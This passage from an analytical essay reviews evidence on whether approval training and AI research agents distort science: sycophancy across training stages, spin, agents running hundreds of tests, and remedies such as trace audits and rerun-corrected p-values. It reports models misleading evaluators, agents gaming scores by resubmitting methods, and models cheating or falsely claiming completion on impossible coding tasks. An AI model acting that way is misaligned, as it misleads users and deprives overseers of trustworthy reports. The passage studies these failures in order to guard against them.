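Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer and could raise its score only by sounding right.

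Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not trade accuracy for reward, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

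They did not repeat the other two versions or use human evaluators. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. It also prints a reply from Wen's team, who argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source.

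The original article mentioned neither restriction and presented its setup as standard practice. The article is therefore weak evidence about ordinary approval training. But the reply describes many readers of science fairly well, because a scientist who reads an agent's summary without opening the trace is in much the same position as a judge who has not seen the passage.

### Claiming what the data do not show

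The experiment closest to spin used a simulated shop. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. A shopper who could see only the prices asked for a feature, such as 5G. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way.

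| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed less than the model's claims did, so training seems to have altered what it told shoppers more than its grasp of the facts.

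The middle row resembles a trial with a non-significant result, where the data leave the benefit uncertain but the abstract claims it anyway. The training also increased paltering, or making true but misleading statements. The spun abstract for trial A is an example, since all its numbers were correct. The paltering figures are less certain because Liang and colleagues used an AI judge to label misleading rhetoric, and the people who checked its work agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

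Like Wen's team, Liang and colleagues compared a model with a trained copy of itself on the same tasks, so the training caused the rise in unfounded claims. But the training rewarded pleasing a shopper who could not inspect the product. A developer whose evaluators checked the assistant's claims might get a different result.

### The same model at each stage

Most models go through instruction tuning, in which they learn to imitate sample answers, after learning to predict text and before approval training. Comparing a finished assistant with a model trained only to predict text therefore measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and approval training.

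*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at every stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and another how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion. A third measured habits in giving personal advice, such as soothing users and accepting their account of events. The table gives each score before and after approval training.

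| Model | Abandoned a correct answer | Agreed with the user's opinion | Protected the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4%, 48.0% | 91.8%, 91.8% | 76.6%, 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5%, 63.8% | 79.6%, 81.8% | 83.9%, 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9%, 45.1% | 84.8%, 92.0% | 74.5%, 73.7% |

Approval training raised four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered four. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as they were at the end of training. One of the largest later increases came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards only answers a computer can check, not approval. During that stage, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

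These results do not completely rule out approval training as a cause of the small models' sycophancy. Larger models that had been through approval training wrote many of the sample answers used in instruction tuning, so the small models could have learned sycophancy from those answers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much bigger effect in OLMo 3. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It gave up the correct answer 12% of the time before approval training and 32% afterwards. Both studies found that this rate rose for OLMo 3 and fell for Tülu 3. The rise for OLMo 3 may have been smaller in Yang and colleagues' study because they used a series of increasingly strong rebuttals, and the model already gave way to these 60% of the time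 before approval training.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise to how OLMo 3's developers built their comparisons. In half of them, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer, because the developers assumed the large model's answer would be better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure. After training on these comparisons alone, the model gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut that rate to 0.6%.

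The comparisons contained no open examples of a model giving in, so a developer checking them for sycophancy would have found nothing wrong. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious comparisons barely helped. If a tendency to spin spreads in the same way, checking the training examples for spun abstracts might not catch it, although none of these studies tested that.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. The study covered 13 versions of models from five families. Every model that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version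 gave up its answers more often than the model it came from.

The models already tended to give in after instruction tuning. Approval training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of OLMo 3. A reply that named a wrong answer had a stronger effect. When a user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the instruction-tuned and finished models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. With the same sentence in the original prompt, the range was 12% to 52%.

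A scientist can put two kinds of pressure on a model. Mentioning the expected finding in the prompt acts on a tendency that seems to come from the training text. Replying "I think the programme worked" to a null result acts on a tendency that developers add later. The experiments with the useless job programme did not include such a reply.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy in the later stages of training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, built from the same text-trained version but given different later training. The newer release was about a tenth as sycophantic. In another pair of models, approval training made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. The effect of approval training therefore depends on which answers it rewards, as the earlier example of evaluators preferring one write-up 55% of the time suggested.

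### Testing scientific writing

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that chatbots' summaries of papers can generalize further than the papers do, and Blakeley McShane and colleagues found that models tend to treat statistical significance as a yes-or-no matter. Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how susceptible 22 models were to spin in medical articles, using three tasks that included detecting it in the abstracts of randomized trials.

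These studies tested how finished models behave, which is what a scientist choosing a chatbot needs to know, but they don't show which stage of training caused the models' mistakes. Models could have learned from journals alone to treat a p-value of 0.05 as a dividing line, since many human authors do the same.

The comparisons between training stages measured agreement, shopping advice and answers to questions, but none of them involved a model writing up an experiment.

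OLMo 3 would suit a test of whether approval training increases spin, because its developers have released a version from each stage of training. Researchers could give the instruction-tuned and approval-trained versions the same trials with non-significant primary outcomes and use a neutrally worded prompt to ask each for an abstract. Raters who did not know which version wrote each abstract could then apply Boutron's classification. If approval training raised the share of abstracts with spin from 40% to 50%, about 400 abstracts from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

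A second experiment could show what in approval training causes the spin. Researchers would train two copies of the instruction-tuned model, one on the choices of evaluators who had seen the trial data and the other on the choices of evaluators who had read only the abstracts. If only the second copy spun its conclusions more than the original model did, the cause would be that its evaluators could not check the abstracts against the data. If both copies did, that would suggest that evaluators like optimistic conclusions even when they can see that the data do not support them.

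Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for a publishable finding would measure the effect of the prompt. It would also show whether approval training makes models more responsive to such requests, which a neutral prompt could miss. The sample answers used for instruction tuning would have to come from people or from models that had never been through approval training, because answers from approval-trained models could pass on the effects of that training.

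## Human biases that approval-trained assistants would lack, keep or intensify

Until somebody compares write-ups from models before and after approval training, predictions about how assistants will distort research have to start from the causes of human distortions. Assistants share only some of those causes. The table's last column shows how well the evidence supports each entry for assistants.

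| Distortion | Human cause | In an AI assistant | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null results nobody writes up | Writing takes weeks, and authors expect rejection | Mostly absent, but the user decides what to submit | Data on human researchers only | Weak |
| Career and money motives | Jobs, grants and sponsors depend on results | Absent in the model, present in its user and developer | Models moved their estimates when prompts named the desired answer | Strong for users, none for developers |
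| Loyalty to a theory | Reputation and years of work | Absent between projects, but agents can cling to a plan | Studies of agents disagree | Mixed |
| Many analyses, one reported | Defensible alternatives and a wish for significance | Intensified | Agents ran hundreds of tests and led with chance findings | Strong |
| Tidy stories | Reviewers like a theory that predicted the data | Kept, and cheaper to produce | Models wrote several theories for one pattern, on request | Weak |
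| Favourable wording | Plain descriptions seem to do worse | Kept or reduced, depending on what training rewards | Small models in shopping and question tasks | Moderate, but indirect |
| Forgetting what was tried | Poor memory and hindsight | Absent if somebody keeps the trace | Logs recorded choices that papers left out | Moderate |

### Motives and memory

Assistants should help most with null results that nobody writes up. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites work by Annie Franco and colleagues, who followed a set of social-science experiments. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published. Much of the loss of null results therefore happened before submission. An assistant can easily draft a report of a failed experiment from the data and code. But authors would still expect journals to reject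 it, and assistants make positive papers easier to write too. If researchers write more of both, the balance in journals may not change.

A model has no career, but its user does, and the user's prompt can convey a preference for a particular result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and allowed only defensible analyses. Asked to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, one agent found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The other, asked for evidence of no link, found no significant link (p = 0.86).

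The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the null result's confidence interval, from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06 per 10 units, includes the other agent's estimate. The agent aiming for a null result got one by choosing a less precise analysis. Each agent had one run, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

An assistant has no long career of defending a theory, but it can still fail to change course within a project. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents routinely ignored evidence they had gathered, adopted hypotheses without testing them, and failed to revise them when the data disagreed. The underlying model mattered much more than the software built around it. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did drop claims that their own tests refuted, but they gave up their most ambitious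 aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. This seems to be a failure to reconsider rather than loyalty to a theory. It may be easier to fix, since a laboratory can give the same data to a new agent that has never seen the hypothesis.

Memory is a simpler problem. Chan's team needed protocols to find outcomes that trialists denied omitting. An agent's trace could reveal such omissions if somebody kept and read it, as happened when Luo and colleagues checked Agent Laboratory's logs. Agents can also lose track of their own work during a long project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) dealt with this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by starting a new session for every attempt and having each agent keep a file of its attempts and their scores.

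### Analyses, stories and wording

Assistants most clearly make matters worse by running more analyses. Wansink's student needed months to search the pizza data, while the agents given the useless job programme ran up to several hundred tests per dataset. Fa and Culjak explain that this speed is safer in programming than in data analysis because a programmer's agent can run each version of the code, and the tests eliminate the versions that fail. An agent that reanalyses one dataset gets no new information, so each attempt adds another plausible account without eliminating any. They also point out that the same agent could try to refute a claim just as easily.

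To tell a tidy story, researchers need a theory that fits the result, and finding one used to take some reading. A model can supply one for any pattern, as Novy-Marx and Velikov demonstrated with stock returns. Models have also learned largely from papers that leave out their authors' wrong guesses. It is less clear whether assistants invent predictions after the fact without being asked, because Novy-Marx and Velikov asked for them.

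The evidence on wording is mixed. Chauhan reports that Peters and Chin-Yee found models' summaries of research overgeneralized between 26% and 73% of the time, and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to do so. But many of the Claude reports on the job programme warned in their opening that the finding might be due to chance. Developers can evidently train a model to write such warnings, though they may lose some customers who prefer findings without them.

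### Filtering papers and changing their author

Journals filter papers, whereas approval training changes the program that writes them, so it can amplify a preference in a way that a filter can't. If a journal receives one careful and one rosy account of every failed trial and picks the rosy one 55% of the time, 55% of the accounts it prints will be rosy. In the earlier example, training an assistant on the same preference raised its share of rosy accounts from 50% to 88%.

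Training on approval also leaves less for outsiders to recover. When a journal rejects a careful account, the account still exists. Turner's team could find the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had them on file. An assistant trained to prefer rosy accounts may never write the careful one. Even if the data and the trace survive, somebody would have to redo the analysis to learn what an honest paper would have contained.

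The findings of Brodeur's team suggest that human authors also change what they write because they expect journals to filter it. But they can stop when the reward disappears, for instance once a journal has accepted their study before the results are known. An approval-trained assistant would probably keep any habit of spin, even in a laboratory's private notes.

### How poor methods spread without cheating

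Selection can also change human authors over academic generations. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, a tenth of which were true. Each laboratory put a certain level of effort into avoiding false positives, and laboratories that put in more effort finished fewer studies. For new hypotheses, journals published every positive finding and no negative ones. At each step, an old laboratory closed and a successful one founded a replacement, which copied the founder's methods with small random changes. No laboratory cheated or changed its methods to win rewards.

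The simulated laboratories began with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. By the model's formulas, each publishes about 8 positive findings in 100 steps, 36% of them false. A laboratory that puts in a fifth of the effort has a 20% false-positive rate and publishes about 20 positive findings, 69% of them false. Low-effort laboratories found more new laboratories, so average effort falls and false findings accumulate.

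Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort still fell to its minimum in runs where half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Some careless laboratories escaped detection, and those had the longest publication lists. In 2023 Smaldino and McElreath corrected a coding error that had kept a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting its success. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* and found a brief burst of replication that the error had hidden, but this burst did not change the conclusions.

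The simulated decline follows from assumptions about what journals publish and how much time careful work takes, so the simulation cannot show how far real science has declined. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011. Average statistical power to detect a small effect was 24% and had not risen over that period, despite complaints about low power. They stress that plenty of good science survives, partly because careers don't depend only on publication counts.

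Approval training resembles the spread of research habits among laboratories in that nobody has to intend the result. But laboratories' methods vary at random, and good or bad habits spread only as fast as students find jobs. A training algorithm calculates which small changes to the model would raise its score and makes them, thousands of times in one training run. Some careful laboratories also survive for a long time, whereas everyone who uses a given model gets the same habits. Training has the advantage that one company sets the reward and can change it for the next model, which no single body could do for science.

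### When many laboratories use one model

Laboratories often make different mistakes, so combining their results partly cancels the errors. Suppose ten laboratories estimate the same effect and each is typically off by 1 point. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten will typically be off by 0.32 points. If the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.5, the average will typically be off by 0.74 points, and even a thousand laboratories would only reduce that to 0.71.

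Two laboratories that use the same model will share some errors but not others. A finding that arose by chance in one laboratory's data will usually disappear in the other's, even if both use the same model. An analytical habit, such as always leaving out managers or preferring one kind of regression, will appear in both. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, showed that whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable. If the replicating laboratory uses the same model, its agreement with the first finding is even weaker evidence.

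Switching to another company's model may not restore much independence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret findings and propose hypotheses in two natural sciences, and their answers converged. The models have probably learned from much of the same text. Yet when Alizadeh's team asked one agent to analyse the same data 20 times, its analyses varied about as much as those of 20 human teams. Variety in methods may therefore not imply variety in ideas.

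Human scientists share errors too. They read the same textbooks, and publication bias pushes nearly all of them towards reporting larger effects, so adding more studies has never cancelled the bias. Widespread use of a few models would add to these shared errors, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Missing null results in the training text

If the published record is biased, models that learn from it may inherit the bias. Chauhan tries to quantify the bias with a "null result gap", the share of published claims presented as positive minus the share that would replicate. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan argues that an AI research system enlarges the gap when it searches the literature, writes a summary and evaluates its own output. Chauhan's multipliers for these stages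 are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which combine to 2.18.

The 92% is plausible. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that over 90% highlighted significant results, while fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. The replication rate is less certain, because it rises to 68% when the same psychology project pools each original result with its replication. The gap then falls to 0.24.

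The gap Chauhan reports measures how much the published papers overclaim. Despite its name, it does not measure missing null results. If a field tested 100 hypotheses, half of them true, without making any errors, and published only the 50 positive findings, half of its results would be missing, but its gap would be zero because every published claim would be true.

The multipliers are harder to defend. Chauhan bases the 1.4 multiplier for searching partly on Franco's finding that strong results are more likely to be published, but that bias already helped to create the gap. The 1.2 for evaluation is based on AI judges' preference for long answers and for whichever answer comes first, which would not necessarily favour positive findings. Chauhan also defines every multiplier as at least 1, so the index could never show a system reducing the bias.

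The result, 2.18, is also too large to be a literal multiplier, because it would raise the psychology gap from 0.56 to 1.22, and the gap cannot exceed 1. If a system presented every psychology claim as positive, the gap would rise to 0.64, or 1.14 times its current size. It could grow further only if the system also picked claims that were less likely to be true. Chauhan calls the product an index rather than a probability and describes the multipliers as first-order estimates, so the 2.18 should not be used as a forecast.

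Chauhan's qualitative point is stronger. A system that finds only the early papers on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, could propose a research programme on it without inventing anything. To avoid this mistake, it would need to find the large 2016 replication that gave the idea little support. Models do not reliably notice such warnings. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or other concerns. Newer models with access to a list of retractions may do better.

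### The developer as sponsor

A tobacco company could influence only the research it paid for or helped to plan. An AI developer can influence research it has never funded, because scientists use its assistant to analyse their data and the developer chooses whose approval the assistant is trained on. Naming the assistant in a paper does not tell readers what the developer rewarded.

The developer's interest is less specific than a tobacco company's. The developer mostly needs satisfied customers, and since customers want different answers, the resulting bias should usually favor whatever answer each customer wants. Some customers lose money on a wrong answer, as drug companies do when an animal result misleads them, which gives the developer a reason to value accuracy.

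An assistant's developer has a stake in a few subjects, such as whether AI raises productivity, destroys jobs or is safe. The agent experiments did not test whether models favour their developers on such questions. Researchers could easily test this by giving an assistant the same safety data many times, labelled as its own developer's in half of the runs and as a competitor's in the rest.

Developers also decide what to disclose. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, which describes the models and their risks, did not mention this. Readers who relied on the card alone would have missed this public claim.

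### Alignment research

Developers have the most at stake in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, because its findings help determine whether a company can release its next model. Some claims in this research can be measured, such as whether a new training method reduces sycophancy on a standard test, but others depend on readers' judgement, such as whether the test results mean that the model is safe to release.

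Chen and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, studied the measurable kind. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception, in small models. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, combined across three to five tests. A further test was hidden from the agents.

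The agents' best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Human researchers had proposed methods for seven of these, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would put the top score more than 2.5 standard errors above its true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

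Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is a very simple form of p-hacking, and the researchers could catch it because the outcome was a number and the logs were complete. The agents also had to write a short paper describing each method before they saw its score, so they could not rewrite the rationale afterwards. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

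Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, worry more about the claims that readers have to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI-written research could mislead people about safety even if no model is trying to. One reason is that approval training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

Suppose a model's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. In total, they catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors, reviewers will catch about 10 errors and still miss about 45. The research will look about five times as reliable to them, although they will miss almost as many errors as before.

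Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement. Nobody has shown that AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human work, which also has to satisfy reviewers. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the expert graders readily found the weaknesses, and AI reviewers had already identified many of them. But those graders had spent months on the same questions, and few readers of a safety report will have done so. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

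The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do well on tasks with clear criteria. It remains uncertain how much of alignment can be reduced to such tasks. Even if a model scores well on a deception test, someone must still judge whether it would be honest in untested situations, and a mistaken judgement might be discovered only after the model's release.

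Combining many results also requires judging how far they depend on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. If the odds start out even, each paper halves them and the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, or fifty times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

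## Remedies adapted to AI research assistants

The human habit that AI assistants most clearly worsen is running many analyses and reporting one. Preregistration aims to prevent this, but a plan constrains researchers only if something is still unknown when they write it. In a clinical trial, the data have not been collected yet, but a researcher who uses an AI model to classify texts usually has the texts already. They can easily rerun the model until a prompt gives the result they want, and then register that prompt as the plan. The article would match the plan, and the result would look reproducible because the same prompt on the same model would give much the same answer.

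### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues therefore make the model the unknown. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, trying as many prompts as they like.
2. They register the whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

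The rule must let an outsider decide whether a new release qualifies. It can name families of models and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers.

The protocol works only if a prompt that biases one model's answers often fails to bias the next model's. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews an AI had written, though all the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days with no treatment in between. The team ran 11 configurations, which differed in wording, settings or number of items per prompt, on 20 models from four developers. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked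 the later day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5%–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2%–83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the preceding model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20.

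These rates look less impressive when compared with how often any configuration crossed the threshold. In the food-diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) did. After a successful hack, the same configuration crossed it on the next model 27% of the time, so the researcher's search had gained almost nothing. The protocol is meant to remove that gain, but about a quarter of the false results still got through. The 53% threshold was also low. A model guessing at random would reach it about 31% of the time, and only two of the 184 results reached the 59% that a one-sided significance test on 100 pairs requires. The task therefore partly measured whether a configuration passed by chance twice. In the peer-review task, 12% of all results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% after a successful hack, so some of those hacks did carry over to the next model.

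At least 60% of hacks still failed when a researcher registered the most hackable configuration so far. Restricting the eligible models to a single developer lowered the protection, though never below 50%, and the samples were small. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as a second run on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not help, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

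Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, a weakness of all preregistration. More importantly, the protocol protects only studies in which a model does the measuring. In the trial of the useless job programme, the agents were free to choose the outcome and the subgroup. A finished regression program gives the same p-value whichever model runs it, so a new model would provide no fresh test. The registered plan also doesn't cover how the abstract will describe the result or whether the question was worth asking.

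### Reading the trace

Authors fill in a reporting checklist by describing what they did, so its accuracy depends on their honesty and memory. When a research agent does the work, a journal could ask for its trace instead. Luo and colleagues tested how much this would help with the four faults they had looked for in automated research systems.

For each fault, the test used 200 projects, half of which contained it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google AI model, looked for the fault either in the finished paper alone or in the paper, logs and code together.

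| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing, which would have scored 50%. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Faults would probably be rarer in real submissions than in this sample, where half the projects were faulty. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a given fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so more than three in four of its flags would be wrong. An editor could use such an audit to decide which papers to examine, but not which to reject.

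Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults, because the systems seldom trained on test data or misused measures in the way the study defined. They edited the code and logs to match. An obvious planted fault may be easier to find than one that an agent introduced on its own. A stronger auditing model might do better than the 2025 model they used.

The biggest gap is that a trace covers only one session. A researcher who runs an agent twenty times can submit the trace of the most favourable run and delete the others, which recreates the file-drawer problem. The company that runs the model could keep a log of all twenty, as the FDA kept the results of unpublished antidepressant trials. But the company would then hold its customers' unpublished research, and has its own interest in what people find out about its product.

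Even a complete trace may not show why an agent preferred one analysis over another. Gunsilius and colleagues received only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, and think that most of the comparison between analyses happened in the part they could not see. An auditor can use a trace to check the wording of a paper's claims against all the results the agent obtained, but it doesn't help with the choice of question, which the researcher usually makes before the session starts.

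### Rerunning the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an AI agent can be made to forget the data and start again, so researchers can measure what it would have done with different results. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a p-value after the agent has finished.

They start with the analysis that the agent reported and draw many random subsets of the data. They run the agent's original code on each subset, which costs almost nothing, and sort the subsets into two groups. In the favourable group, the code gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one. They then give subsets from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often each copy chooses the original analysis. If p is the reported p-value, a is the share of copies that choose the analysis in the favourable group, and b is the share in the other group, then

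corrected p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one. It measures how much more likely the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks this good than in general. If the agent ignores the results, a and b are equal and the multiplier is 1, so the p-value doesn't change.

The brief on immigration and the welfare state gives a worked example. Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets (a = 0.158) and 32 of 500 others (b = 0.064). The corrected p-value is (0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064), or about 0.030, which is 2.4 times the reported value. The finding is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than Luna reported.

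For the useless job programme, the median multiplier was about 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With 640 reruns per finding, the correction cut the share of Luna's main findings that counted as significant from 98% to 5.1%. On the disguised real studies it cut the share from 97% to 5.9%.

The correction also discards some real effects. When the job programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect in 79% of the datasets, while the corrected test gave a significant result in about half. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. A researcher who already knows what to test should write down the test in advance and run only that one.

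A researcher who does want the agent to explore can keep half of the participants out of its reach, let it explore the other half, and test its chosen analysis once on the half held back. This takes much less computation than the correction because the agent runs only once. A planned test with 80% power on all the participants would have about 51% power on half of them, roughly what the correction achieves. Gunsilius and colleagues mention this approach but object that it limits what the agent can do with the data. It also fails if the researcher asks the agent for another idea after a disappointing test.

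The correction takes a lot of computing because it needs so many reruns. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 for each finding in the simulations, 1,000 for the immigration brief and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The reruns also need the same version of the model, and developers withdraw old versions. Luo and colleagues had to replace a model in one of the systems they tested because Anthropic had deprecated it.

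The method also rests on several assumptions:

- The researcher writes the prompt without having seen any results and does not revise it afterwards.
- The participants, or larger units such as countries, are independent of one another, which rules out time series and neighbouring regions.
- The agent's p-value would be correct if somebody had chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agent accurately describes the analysis it ran and can tell whether two analyses are the same. It does not have to be right about why it chose one.
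- The agent chooses the analysis often enough for researchers to measure the rate. In 19 of 99 findings about the job programme, no rerun chose the original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate.
- The agent's choices depend on the results about as strongly in a small subset as in the full data.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. A pattern that is strong enough for the agent to pick out in the full data may be too weak to detect in a tenth of it, so the reruns could understate the selection. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that more reruns cannot fix this.

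The assumption about the prompt matters most in everyday use, because a scientist who rewrites the prompt after each answer adds selection that the reruns cannot detect. The method also takes the question in the prompt as given, even if a sponsor chose it. It corrects the p-value but not the way the finding is described, so a researcher could report a corrected p-value of 0.19 in a supplementary file and still call the finding compelling in the paper's abstract.

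### Rewarding the design before the results exist

Journals accept a registered report before anyone knows the results. The equivalent in training an AI model would be for evaluators to score the model's plan, including its question, outcome, sample size and analysis, before any results existed. After the study, they would score only whether the model had followed the plan and whether its conclusion matched the data. A model that wrote up trial A would then get the same score for a p-value of 0.13 as for one of 0.003.

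Luo and colleagues tested one premise of this idea and found that reward functions with access to test results use them. But they did not try a scorer that could see only the design, and their experiment concerned how a system picks among finished experiments, not how a developer trains a model. None of the four teams whose proposals this section describes trained a model on a results-blind reward, so their work cannot show whether such a reward would make a model more willing to report null results. Developers of research systems could adopt a smaller version now by hiding the test results until the scorer has made its choice, which is ordinary good practice in machine learning.

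Rewarding models for their research plans would give them new ways to please evaluators. A model might learn to write plans that sound rigorous but leave the important choices open, as many human plans do, or to pick questions with safe answers. The AI Scientist v2 already favoured easy benchmarks when writing up its idea, before running any experiments. Rewarding the plan would not have discouraged this unless the evaluators knew how hard each benchmark was.

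Wording would remain a problem in the second stage. Somebody would have to check the conclusion against the data, because evaluators who read only the abstract could again reward spin.

### Asking agents to refute their own findings

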